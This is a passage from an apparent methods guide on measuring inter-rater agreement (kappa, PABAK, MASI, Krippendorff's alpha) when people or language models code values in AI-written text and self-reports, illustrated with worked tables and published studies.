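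Neither measure corrects for chance. If we shuffled A's and B's codes for the common hedge, positive agreement would still be about 0.91 and negative agreement about 0.08, so the observed positive agreement of 0.92 is hardly evidence that the auditors can recognise the hedge. Correcting either measure for chance, as kappa does for overall agreement, gives 0.04 again.

Kappa and the separate figures are therefore useful together. Kappa shows that the auditors agreed little more than they would have if their codes had been shuffled, and negative agreement shows where that would affect someone using the data. This matters most when the purpose of an audit is to examine the exceptions, perhaps because the interesting case is a model that stops doubting its self-reports.

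### Rare codes in two studies of AI text

Researchers who get a low kappa for a rare code often blame the statistic. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) do so in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, released in September 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference. They audited whether a chatbot had followed its instructions while guiding people through career decisions. Two people coded 100 of the chatbot's messages and 100 of the users'.

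Nepal and colleagues report a kappa of at least 0.65 for ten of the 12 coded fields. The exceptions were "challenge", for messages in which the chatbot raised a doubt the user hadn't mentioned, and "insight", for users' conclusions about themselves. They call these the scheme's rarest codes and also report PABAK for both to correct for rarity.

The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of how often the coders used three of the codes.

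| | Kappa | PABAK | Observed agreement | Times used by both coders combined | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 11 | 0.36 |
| Advice | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Insight | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 30 | 0.60 |

The challenge code had about half the kappa of the advice code, even though the coders used the two almost equally often, so rarity can't explain the difference. Insight was more common than advice in the sample but still had a lower kappa. Nepal and colleagues give a better explanation elsewhere in the paper, where they say the hardest judgement in the codebook was deciding whether a doubt came from the chatbot or the user.

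The reconstruction also suggests auditor bias. The coders disagreed on whether seven messages contained a challenge, and kappa rounds to 0.34 only if the same coder found the challenge in all seven. One coder would then have found challenges in 2% of messages and the other in 9%. The paper's conclusion that the chatbot rarely challenged users would hold at either rate, but its estimate of 1.2% for the full set of conversations is less reliable than a PABAK of 0.86 suggests.

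Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a much larger study, *Same question, different history*. They asked 11 language models who deserved credit for disputed inventions such as the radio. Two of these models also acted as auditors, though neither coded its own answers. The auditors recorded whether each answer presented one inventor as settled fact without mentioning a rival, which the study calls erasure. Only 4.6% of answers did. The auditors agreed on 97.0% of the answers they both coded, with a kappa of 0.60, which Guey and colleagues describe as "reflecting the rarity of erasure rather than disagreement".

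The figures imply that, in every 1,000 answers, both auditors found erasure in about 24 and only one found it in about 30. Positive agreement was therefore only about 0.6, so when either auditor reported an erasure, there was roughly a 40% chance that the other did not. The rarity of erasure helps explain why 97% agreement gives a kappa no higher than 0.60, but the auditors also disagreed about more cases of erasure than they agreed on.

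## How does the set of categories change the agreement?

Two auditors' agreement depends partly on the codes they could choose from. In an invented example, auditors A and B coded whether a model endorses a value, qualifies its support or declines to take a position.

| | B: endorses | B: qualifies | B: declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: endorses | 30 | 8 | 0 | 38 |
| A: qualifies | 7 | 25 | 5 | 37 |
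| A: declines | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 37 | 38 | 25 | 100 |

The auditors agree on 75 answers, and kappa is 0.62. Suppose the team then decides three codes are too many and merges two of them.

| Codes merged | Question that remains | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Which of the three? | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Endorses and qualifies | Does the model decline? | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
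| Qualifies and declines | Does it endorse without reservation? | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Endorses and declines | Does it qualify its support? | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Merging two codes turns every disagreement between them into an agreement, but it also raises expected agreement, the agreement that would occur by chance. A and B disagreed 15 times over "endorses" and "qualifies", so merging those codes removes 15 of their 25 disagreements. They never disagreed over "endorses" and "declines", so merging those codes leaves observed agreement at 0.75 and raises only expected agreement.

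With three codes, merging any two is the same as comparing the third with everything else. The three merged kappas are therefore the per-code kappas, whose weighted average, as noted earlier, is overall kappa. Each weight is one minus the expected agreement:

(0.375 × 0.73 + 0.469 × 0.68 + 0.469 × 0.47) / (0.375 + 0.469 + 0.469) = 0.62

The original kappa is an average of the three kappas produced by merging two codes, so unless those three are equal, some merge must raise kappa and another must lower it. Warrens (2010) proved in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* that this holds for three or more codes, apart from trivial tables. Warrens (2012) extended the result to more than two auditors in *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased*.

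Merging two codes raises kappa if the ratio of observed to chance-expected disagreement between them is higher than the ratio for the whole table. In the example, the ratio for the whole table is 38%. Merging "qualifies" with either "endorses" or "declines" would raise kappa, because the ratio is 53% for both pairs. Merging "endorses" with "declines" would lower it, because the ratio for that pair is zero.

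Repeatedly merging categories can change kappa a lot. Warrens gives a five-category table of the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons, with a kappa of 0.18. One series of merges down to two categories raises kappa to 0.41, and another lowers it to −0.28.

The averaging also means that rare codes hardly affect the overall kappa. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average*, compares people's religion at age 16 with their religion in 2004. The kappa for "Jewish" is 0.86, the highest of the four categories, but it has only about 4% of the weight in the overall kappa of 0.67. Poor agreement on an equally rare code would be just as hard to notice in the overall kappa.

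A team that chooses its merges after seeing the results can therefore nearly always report a higher kappa. In the example, the merge that gives the highest kappa combines full endorsement with qualified support, which the audit may have been meant to distinguish. Warrens warns against merging on statistical grounds alone, because the new categories may be more reliable but make less sense.

The choice of categories can also change which system ranks first. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* reduced a five-point scale to three categories in three ways. When it combined scores of 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest weighted kappa, at 0.19, and Gemini 3 Pro had 0.15. When it combined 1, 2 and 3 instead, Gemini led with 0.50 to Claude's 0.45.

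### The number of codes

Percentage agreement is usually lower when the list of codes is longer. Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, combined 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies of word meanings, speech sounds and intonation, and found this relationship in all three fields. They think coders have more trouble remembering long lists and making fine distinctions, though part of the effect may be statistical.

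Their result doesn't apply directly to kappa, which they left out because too few studies reported it. If auditors would otherwise make the same decisions, splitting a code can't raise observed agreement, but it also lowers expected agreement, so kappa can rise. In the example, a team that began with "qualifies" and "any other response" would have a kappa of 0.47. Splitting the second code into "endorses" and "declines" would raise kappa to 0.62, with observed agreement still at 75%. A finer scheme may also leave kappa unchanged. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), kappa for AI-written text was 0.81 both for whether a value was present and for a four-way code that added the text's stance.

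### Overlapping values

Two auditors can understand an answer the same way and still choose different codes because the codes overlap. In *Agree to Disagree*, a blog post about coding values in parliamentary speeches, Pretnar Žagar gives the example of "compassion" and "empathy", which count as a complete mismatch although they mean nearly the same thing.

Many value codebooks use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence (the welfare of people close to us) and universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature) express compatible motives, while values on opposite sides compete. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues asked language models to pick the main value in short Russian texts. About 51% of the models' errors were between neighbours, compared with the 24% expected if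 their wrong answers were shuffled.

Some confusions went mostly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They mistook stimulation and hedonism for each other at similar rates, 18.2% and 14.5%. Human auditors may confuse other pairs, but the direction of their confusions is also worth checking. If auditors mistake two codes for each other about equally often, the codes may well overlap too much to keep separate. A one-way confusion seems more likely to come from a faulty definition, which the team could correct without losing a code. For instance, a rule that benevolence needs an identifiable person or group might move some of the mislabelled answers back to universalism.

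Teams can also keep both codes and give partial credit when auditors choose similar ones, as weighted kappa does for ordered codes. Krippendorff's alpha would allow a distance based on Schwartz's circle, with neighbouring values close together and opposite values far apart. This suits an audit that mainly needs the broad type of value. If the audit's conclusions depend on telling benevolence from universalism, partial credit would make the coding look more reliable than it is.

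### An "unclear" code

An "unclear" code records which answers were difficult to code, but the team then has to decide whether to include those answers in the agreement figure. Suppose the 100 answers in the first table came from a set of 120, and auditor A marked the other 20 as "unclear" while auditor B coded them all as "qualifies". Kappa stays at 0.62 if the team drops those 20 answers, but falls to 0.47 if it treats "unclear" as a fourth code.

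*A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.77 for 301 of the 360 metaphors in its reliability test, leaving out the 59 that one or both coders excluded. This alpha is a fair measure of agreement on metaphors that both coders thought they could interpret, but coders working alone on new material would also have to decide which ones to exclude.

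Auditors differ in how readily they abstain. In the parliamentary experiment, one annotator abstained on seven of 20 speeches, and another assigned values to most of the speeches that the first had marked "none". Pretnar Žagar offered separate codes for "none" and "more_context". This distinction is useful for audits because "none" means the auditor found no value in the answer, while "more_context" leaves the question open. If a codebook combines them, readers can't tell how many answers expressed no value.

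### Stated and implied values

Suppose a model outputs, "I would tell the user about my mistake even if they hadn't noticed it." The sentence names no value, so one auditor might infer honesty, another might infer responsibility, and a third might code nothing because the codebook seems to require a value to be stated explicitly.

When auditors have to infer a value, their own values may affect what they code. *Whose Values?* (2025) reports an average rank correlation of only 0.20 between pairs of people who rated social media posts for 19 values. For eight of the values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they found it in a post. The paper suggests that people may project their own values onto what they read. Comparing each rater with the average of the others raised the correlation to 0.26, so the raters had a weak common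 view.

An audit could code stated and implied values separately and calculate agreement for each. It could also require auditors to mark the words that support a code. The ValuesML guidelines, described in *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026), require this for news and political manifestos. Annotators highlight the shortest passage that expresses a value, assign one or more of 19 values, and can record whether the text presents the value as attained or constrained. The attained or constrained label helps with negation, since a complaint that a policy destroys freedom is still about freedom.

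The codebook must also specify whose values to code. Pretnar Žagar quotes a British MP who said that many colleagues saw driverless cars as a threat to their hobby, but asked them to think of people who hate driving. An annotator could code the colleagues' attachment to safety and independence, or the speaker's support for progress and convenience. Even "independence" could apply to either side. The same difficulty arises when a model says, "Anthropic wants me to be safe, and I mostly agree," because the model's own position appears only in the second clause, after the developer's value.

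### One code or several for each answer

A codebook may require auditors to choose the main value in an answer. If an answer expresses both honesty and kindness, two auditors may recognise both values but disagree about which is the main one.

The human validation by Chetvergov and colleagues may include many cases like this. Two people each chose one value for each of 1,000 texts that already had a label from two language models. Both people chose that label for 611 texts, exactly one did for 339, and neither did for 50. The 339 split decisions could be close calls between two reasonable readings, but some may be errors, and we can't tell which because each person had to choose a single value.

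If auditors can assign several codes to a statement, they don't have to choose between them. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) uses arguments that annotators labelled with one to five of 54 values by answering yes-or-no questions. But auditors can then differ in how many codes they assign. There are also several ways to measure agreement, which can give very different results. In this invented example, two auditors could assign any of four codes: honesty, care, safety and curiosity.

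| | First auditor | Second auditor | Exact match | Jaccard | MASI | Decisions that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | Honesty | Honesty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Answer 2 | Honesty, care | Honesty | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 3 of 4 |
| Answer 3 | Care | Care, safety | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 3 of 4 |
| Answer 4 | Safety | Honesty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Answer 5 | Care, safety | Care, safety | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
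| Average | | | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

**Per-code kappa.** If we treat each code as a separate yes-or-no question, Cohen's kappa is 0.62 for honesty, 0.62 for care and 0.17 for safety, so the safety code needs the most attention. Kappa for curiosity is undefined because neither auditor used that code, so the average of the four kappas is undefined too. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) describes a common solution called pooled kappa, which averages observed and expected agreement separately across the codes, then puts the two averages into the kappa formula.

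**Jaccard similarity and MASI** compare the auditors' whole sets of codes. Jaccard similarity is the number of codes both auditors chose divided by the number that either chose. For answer 2, they share one code out of two, which gives 0.50. *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) introduced a stricter version. MASI multiplies the Jaccard similarity by 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a code the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. Subtracting either similarity from 1 gives a distance.

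Neither measure corrects for chance by itself, but a team can use either distance in Krippendorff's alpha, which does. In the example, alpha is 0.39 with Jaccard, 0.34 with MASI, and 0.25 when only exact matches count. "MASI = 0.53" and "alpha with MASI = 0.34" describe the same five answers, so a report needs to state which one it gives.

**Multi-label agreement.** The framework that Menzner and Leidner published in October 2026 counts every decision about every code, including decisions not to use it. The auditors made four decisions about each of five answers and matched on 16 of 20, so observed agreement is 0.80. The framework's main version calculates expected agreement for each code as Scott's pi does, from how often the two auditors together used it, and then averages the results. The average is 0.63, so the coefficient is (0.80 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) = 0.46. Moons and Vandervieren had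 arrived at the same formula for unweighted codes a year earlier, as an extension of Fleiss' kappa. Their version also lets a team give important codes more weight.

The coefficient is a weighted average of the per-code figures, as in the merging example. Curiosity has no weight, so removing it from the codebook would leave the coefficient at 0.46. But observed agreement would fall from 0.80 to 0.73, because five of the matches were cases where no auditor used that code. The framework also has a version based on Gwet's AC1, which would fall from 0.68 to 0.47.

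A long list of values can greatly inflate raw agreement, because two auditors match on every value that neither chooses. If each chooses three values from a list of 67 and they have none in common, they still match on 61 of the 67 decisions, or 91%. Menzner and Leidner give a small example with 31 types of media bias, 20 of which no annotator used. Removing the unused types leaves the main coefficient at 0.23 but lowers the AC1 version from 0.90 to 0.65.

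The choice between these methods depends on whether leaving out a code means the auditor judged that it didn't apply. If auditors answer a separate question about every value, their joint omissions are real judgements. If they scan a long list and pick what stands out, they probably never considered most of the values they omitted, so Jaccard or MASI is more suitable. Per-code figures are useful either way, since none of the overall coefficients shows that agreement was weak on safety.

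### Where a unit begins and ends

All these calculations assume that the auditors judged the same pieces of text. If they choose their own passages, they can also disagree about where each statement begins and ends. Suppose one auditor marks a 20-word passage as a single statement about honesty, while another divides it into two ten-word statements, both about honesty. They gave every word the same code, but the second auditor counted twice as many statements.

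In *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, Krippendorff (2014) argues that the reliability of later coding is uncertain unless researchers also test how reliably coders find the relevant passages. An early coefficient compared only the number of passages each coder marked, so two coders could appear to agree after marking different ones. Krippendorff's versions of alpha use the length and position of each passage instead. One penalises mismatched boundaries by adding up the lengths of the parts that only one coder marked, so the two auditors of the honesty passage would not get a perfect score.

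In Krippendorff's worked example, two observers mark nine units in one text and assign them values from 1 to 5. Agreement on which parts are relevant is 0.34. For the stretches that both observers marked, agreement on the codes is 0.46 if the values are treated as unordered and 0.74 if they are treated as a scale with equal steps. A coefficient that combines boundaries and unordered codes gives 0.49. If the observers reported only the 0.74, readers wouldn't know that it covers about two-fifths of the text, or that the observers had trouble agreeing on what to code.

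Other researchers use the F1 score to measure agreement on passages. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) uses Fleiss' kappa where annotators chose from fixed labels, but F1 where they marked arguments in the text. F1 treats one annotator's passages as correct and the other's as predictions. For two annotators, it has the same formula as positive agreement, so it doesn't correct for chance either.

It is easier to define the units before coding begins. Campbell, Quincy and colleagues recommend this for interview transcripts, particularly if one knowledgeable coder will code all of them. *Reliability in Coding Open-Ended Data* notes that interviews with people can be hard to divide because respondents digress, backtrack and don't speak in text units. An interview with an AI system at least comes in separate answers, which are an obvious unit.

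A larger unit avoids disputes over boundaries, but a long answer may contain several positions, so auditors need several codes or a rule for choosing one. Common codes also appear in a larger share of units. In the earlier example, a hedge appeared in 20 of 50 answers across ten interviews, so every interview could contain one. Two accurate auditors would then have a kappa of 1 if they coded by answer, but an undefined kappa if they coded by interview.

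### What value schemes have yielded on other texts

Three studies give some idea of how well people agree when they code values. The studies used short Russian texts, interviews with people, and parliamentary speeches, not AI self-reports.

| | Material | Codes | Choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chetvergov and colleagues | 1,000 short texts | 10 | One value per text | 62.4% of pairs, kappa 0.58 |
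| Kostina and colleagues | 12 two-hour interviews | 58, then mapped to 10 | Most prominent values | Alpha 0.389 |
| Pretnar Žagar | Excerpts from speeches in Finnish and Slovenian | 67 | Up to three values | Mostly poor |

Agreement is lower in the studies with longer lists of codes, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the number of codes.

Chetvergov and colleagues selected texts that were probably easier to label than average. Two language models labelled 43,165 texts, and the researchers kept only the 14,516 on which the models agreed. They then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each of the ten values. This made the values equally common, which avoided the low kappas that occur when some codes are much more common than others. The annotators could consult definitions and examples throughout.

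The six experts in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) had a much harder task. They read translated interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and families, and identified the most prominent of 58 values. People rarely name their values in such interviews, and two hours of talk will contain evidence for many. The experts' choices were then mapped to Schwartz's ten basic values. The paper reports an alpha of 0.389 but doesn't specify whether it refers to the 58 values or the ten, or which distance was used to calculate it. If it refers to the ten, this study and the Russian one measured agreement on the same number of codes. The alpha is also likely to be imprecise because there were only 12 interviews.

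For the speeches, Pretnar Žagar calculated alpha, Jaccard and a weighted kappa for several labels. Only the Finnish kappa exceeded 0.2. The post attributes the low agreement partly to the length of the list, since annotators could form 50,184 sets of up to three values and had about a 0.002% chance of choosing the same one. That calculation treats all sets as equally likely, and kappa and alpha already correct for chance agreement. The overlapping values, the different habits of abstaining and the uncertainty about whose values to code seem to be better explanations, and they would lower agreement with a shorter list too.

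To isolate the effect of the number of codes, a team would need the same auditors to code the same answers with a long list and a short one, with enough time between rounds to forget their first choices. A simpler test is to calculate agreement on the 58 values, then again after mapping them to ten. This keeps the auditors and texts constant, but people who choose from 58 values may read an interview differently from people who see only ten.

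## How well have people agreed when coding values in AI-written text?

People seem to agree much better about values in AI-written text than they did about speeches and interviews. One study reports kappas of about 0.8. In another, a model first listed the values in each conversation, and reviewers then accepted 98.8% of the results. That figure measures how often reviewers found the model's list acceptable, not how well two people agree when they code the same text independently, without seeing anyone else's codes.

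### Checking a model's list of values

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used Claude models to extract the values that Claude expressed in 308,210 conversations with users. To protect privacy, nobody at Anthropic read those conversations, so six reviewers checked the method on 80 other conversations that users had submitted as feedback.

The model could describe a value in any one to four words, and it produced 3,307 different labels. Two people labeling independently would seldom choose the same words, so Huang and colleagues had reviewers check the model's output instead. Reviewers thought of the values they would have listed, then checked whether the model's list covered them and whether its reasoning read too much or too little into the conversation. They accepted 98.8% of the lists of Claude's values, 93.8% of the lists of users' values, and 90.0% of the codes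 for how Claude responded to users' values.

Reviewers also accepted 98.8% of a narrower list, the part of the study closest to value statements, which was limited to what the AI explicitly says about its beliefs, preferences or intentions. In one published example, a user wants a chatbot to prove that Islam forbids currency trading. The chatbot declines to give a personal opinion and recommends asking a scholar. The model listed "epistemic humility" and "deference to expertise" as the stated values, and a reviewer would have little reason to reject either. Someone coding the reply without seeing the model's list might well have written "neutrality", which the model included only in its broader list.

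Huang and colleagues state that they did not test inter-rater reliability and call this a limitation. Their margins of error are consistent with 80 judgements for each type of output, or one per conversation. If each conversation was judged only once, nobody can calculate agreement from the data.

Anthropic has since also used four axes, such as warmth versus rigour, to describe the values Claude expresses. Two people could score the same conversations on these axes and measure their agreement with an ICC, which is hardly possible with thousands of free-form labels.

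### What the reviewers found difficult

Reviewers struggled to separate ordinary helpfulness from a value that Claude was actively expressing. Huang and colleagues counted ordinary service as a value because it is a large part of what the system expresses. "Helpfulness" and "professionalism" were the two most common values, each in about 23% of conversations, so a team that excluded ordinary service could get a very different ranking from the same text.

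The second difficulty was distinguishing Claude's own values from those in text it wrote on request. If a user asks for a prayer, religious devotion shapes the answer, but it isn't clear that Claude holds that value. Reviewers found this harder with real-world material such as marketing copy than with fiction. An auditor would have the same problem if an interviewer asked a model to write a speech defending its developer.

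Degrees of support were also hard to judge. The model chose the response type from seven fixed codes, six ranging from strong support to strong resistance and one for conversations without values. It often chose "strong support" when Claude had only written persuasive text on request. Reviewers accepted the response type less often than any other output, although its short, fixed list of codes would have made it the easiest to code independently.

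The instructions for stated values addressed the first two difficulties by telling the model to ignore ordinary politeness and any value-laden text the user had requested. The instructions for the broader list had neither rule, yet reviewers accepted 98.8% of the codes from both. An acceptance rate may therefore be a poor way to judge a coding rule, even one that would change many of the codes.

### Two reviewers of the same tags

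In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), language models recommended one of two treatments in difficult medical cases and explained why. Another model tagged each sentence of the explanations with any of four values: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Two people then separately marked the tags on the same 1,119 sentences as correct or incorrect, which yields a figure for how often they agreed.

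The first reviewer accepted the tags on 955 of 1,116 sentences (85.6%), having skipped three, and the second accepted 957 of 1,119 (85.5%). They agreed on 1,035 of the 1,116 sentences that both had judged, or 92.7%. Chandak and colleagues don't give a kappa, but these figures are enough to calculate one:

expected agreement = 0.8557 × 0.8552 + 0.1443 × 0.1448 = 0.7527

kappa = (0.9274 − 0.7527) / (1 − 0.7527) = 0.71

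Each reviewer rejected the model's tags on about 161 sentences, and the other reviewer also rejected about 120 of these, or about three-quarters. That is fairly good agreement about whether the tags were justified, but it doesn't show that the reviewers would have chosen the same tags themselves.

One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. A sentence about sparing a patient a painful operation could express beneficence or nonmaleficence. Two people coding it without seeing a model's tag might disagree, but if they see that the model tagged it "beneficence", both may accept that as reasonable, which raises their agreement. In a small example from *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which coded people's survey answers, one researcher noticed that seeing a model's codes had made her more sensitive to the category "Obedient".

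The other problem is that Chandak and colleagues' reviewers did not look for missing tags, so a model that tagged only the most obvious sentences could have passed with a perfect score. The sample also included 184 sentences with no tags, which gave the reviewers nothing to reject. If they accepted all of these, they accepted only about 83% of the sentences that did have tags. Kappa would hardly change, at 0.70. Huang and colleagues' check was better at catching omissions because their reviewers had to consider whether the list covered the values they had in mind. However, a reviewer who has just read a plausible list may not notice what it leaves out.

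### The same codes, approved and then coded blind

The study by Chandak and colleagues also allows an unusually direct comparison between approving codes and assigning them. GPT-5.2 drafted their 50 medical cases, including codes for whether each of the two treatments promoted, violated or was neutral towards each of the four values. One physician could edit the case and its codes, and a second then had to approve the result. Physicians changed the codes in 36% of the cases that were kept.

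Eight physicians later recoded all the cases, with two or three coding each case, without seeing the approved codes or each other's. Their codes matched the approved ones 70% of the time and each other's 59.0% of the time, with an ordinal alpha of 0.53. They had all helped to build or approve the original cases, so physicians new to the material might have agreed less.

In 83% of the disagreements, one physician chose "neutral" and the other didn't. They mostly disagreed about whether a treatment involved a value at all, and much less often about whether it promoted or violated that value. Auditors of value statements will probably disagree in a similar way, since it is often harder to decide whether a passing remark about honesty counts as a value than whether the remark is favourable.

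The disagreements affected the study's results. Chandak and colleagues used the codes to infer which values 12 language models prioritized. When they used the physicians' new codes wherever a majority supported them, the top value stayed the same for only six models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for only two. The comparison between models and physicians changed less, with the same models closest to the physicians and the same ones furthest away.

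### Two people code 240 pieces of advice

In the main reliability test of *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, two people independently coded 240 pieces of advice that GPT-4o had written for users facing a dilemma. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they decided whether the advice involved that value and, if so, whether it encouraged the value, discouraged it or was neutral.

The kappas of 0.81 mentioned earlier, for presence and for presence with stance, come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the same figure for presence with stance but 0.75 for presence alone. The paper doesn't explain the difference, state how the ten values were combined, or report how often the two people found a value absent.

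Its other results give a rough idea of the last of these. A model judge applied the same scheme to GPT-4o's answers to all 4,941 dilemmas and found a value in about 20% of the places where one could occur. Security appeared in 62% of the answers and hedonism in 3%. The two people may have found values more often because the judge had instructions to leave out doubtful ones. At the judge's rate, a kappa of 0.81 would mean that the two people agreed on about 94% of decisions, and that when one found a value, the other did too about 85% of the time.

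At that rate, the kappas of 0.75 and 0.81 can't both come from the same table of decisions. Two people who disagree about whether a value is present still disagree after they add its stance, so adding stance can't reduce the number of disagreements. Kappa could rise from 0.75 to 0.81 only if expected disagreement grew by at least 31%, but with values present in a fifth of places, adding stance could increase it by about 8% at most.

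The conflict may come from how the values were combined. The simplest method puts all 2,400 decisions (240 texts times ten values) into one table. With that method, two people who never read the advice, but said yes to security 62% of the time, to hedonism 3% of the time and so on, would get a kappa of about 0.21 just from knowing which values are common. Calculating chance agreement separately for each value removes this advantage, and would lower a kappa of 0.81 to about 0.76, close to the figure in the main text. Either way, this is the strongest result among these studies for independent coding of values in AI-written text.

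People can disagree even when they see the intended answer. For the same paper, two people judged whether 202 dilemmas suited the particular value that GPT-4o had rewritten them to emphasise. They could see which value it was, but their kappa was only 0.53.

### Two studies of rules and rights

In other studies, people judged AI-written answers against a standard, which is close to coding values. For *UDHRBench* (2026), two annotators coded answers as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Each then reviewed 135 answers that the other had coded. They agreed on 81.9% of these 270 answers, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.80. If they used the three codes about equally, unweighted kappa would be about 0.73.

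The two annotators had also written the questions, so they probably shared an understanding of the codes that outsiders would lack. The description of the check does not specify whether they could see each other's codes. They also made sure that at least a third of the answers were misaligned. This is a sensible way to test whether people recognise misaligned answers, but kappa would probably be lower if such answers were rare.

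In *SpecEval* (2025), three paid raters judged whether each answer complied with a statement in the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Most answers complied, and *SpecEval* attributes its low kappas to this. But negative agreement would show whether the raters also disagreed about which answers did not comply.

Nepal and colleagues coded features of a conversation, not values, but their procedure would suit an audit. Their two coders practised on 40 messages, discussed their disagreements and revised the codebook. The researchers then measured agreement on new messages, each shown with the two before it for context. Agreement can be much higher when it is measured on text the coders have already discussed. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), agreement among three people rose from 0.46 to 0.79 after one of them ruled on the disagreements.

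The table lists the five checks of values or rights that have a published result.

| | Text and unit | Codes | People | Independent coding? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 80 conversations | Open list of values | 6 | No, they checked a model's list | 98.8% accepted, no agreement figure |
| Chandak and colleagues, tag review | 1,119 sentences of medical advice | Tags for 4 values, correct or incorrect | 2 | No, both saw a model's tags | 92.7% agreement, kappa 0.71 |
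| Chandak and colleagues, blind coding | 50 AI-drafted cases edited by physicians, 8 codes each | Promotes, neutral, violates | 8, with 2 or 3 per case | Yes | 59.0% agreement, alpha 0.53 |
| *Pseudo-Deliberation* | 240 pieces of advice | 10 values, with stance | 2 | Yes | Kappa 0.75 or 0.81 for presence, 0.81 with stance |
| *UDHRBench* | 270 answers about human rights | 3 levels of alignment | 2 | Unclear | 81.9% agreement, weighted kappa 0.80 |

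### Almost nothing on direct self-reports

The coders behind these agreement figures read advice to users, medical explanations and answers about human rights, not interviews in which someone asked an AI system about its own values or goals. Only Huang and colleagues' list of stated values resembles such interviews, and it has an acceptance rate but no agreement figure.

*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) coded claims that AI agents made about their identity on Moltbook, an online community for such agents. The original plan was to check the coding model's results against posts coded by hand. The study used a second model instead, so it has no figure for agreement between people.

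Welfare interviews would be the most relevant material. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers automated and manual interviews, as well as outside assessments by Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist. According to *Eleos AI Research* (2026), a third-party summary, the Eleos assessment relied mainly on what the model said about itself in interviews, and found that the model readily speaks as though it has subjective experiences but routinely qualifies such language.

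Both findings depend on coding decisions. One reader may count "What I find most frustrating is…" as a claim to feel frustration, while another takes it as an ordinary way to introduce a problem. Two outside assessors can settle this only if both code the same answers with the same codebook.

The kappas of about 0.8 for advice and human rights are therefore weak evidence of how well people would agree when coding self-reports. A model asked directly about honesty will usually name the value, which should make its presence easier to code than in advice that only implies it. But self-reports also contain hedges about training and uncertain introspection, and the people who coded GPT-4o's advice had no codes for these hedges.

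## What changes when some of the auditors are language models?

Few teams can afford to have two people code a thousand interviews, so language models often do the coding. The same agreement statistics can be calculated for models, but the results are harder to interpret. Agreement is persuasive partly because two people who code separately are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same answer, and two models trained on much the same text are more likely to do so.

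Suppose two language models judge whether each of 100 answers endorses a value, and half of the answers do. Each model miscodes 20 answers, ten that endorse the value and ten that don't, so each has an accuracy of 0.80. If both miscode the same 20, their codes are identical and kappa is 1. If their errors are independent, they share only about four, and kappa is 0.36, even though each model is just as accurate. A person who coded every answer correctly would disagree with each model on 20 answers, which would reveal the errors.

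### How often models share errors

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with a trusted answer. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.87 between two of the models, compared with 0.71 if their errors had been independent.

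Hossain and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

The average of the three models' ratings is as precise as the average from 1.4 judges with independent errors. For a panel of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, the equivalent number is 3.5. This number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

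Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families had the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes. The models judged whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or left it open, and Kohli compared their labels with the most common choice of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same label to 319 items, and about 29 of those labels were wrong.

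About half of the mistaken labels on those 51 items were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only a sixth of all items. If an audit's model coders all leaned towards one value in this way, adding more of them would not correct the published rate.

Using models from different companies may not help much. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one was only 0.07, but the smaller models made more errors. The majority vote of a mixed panel of 11 was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Neither study involved coding value statements, so the correlations could be higher or lower for that task.

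### Rerunning one model

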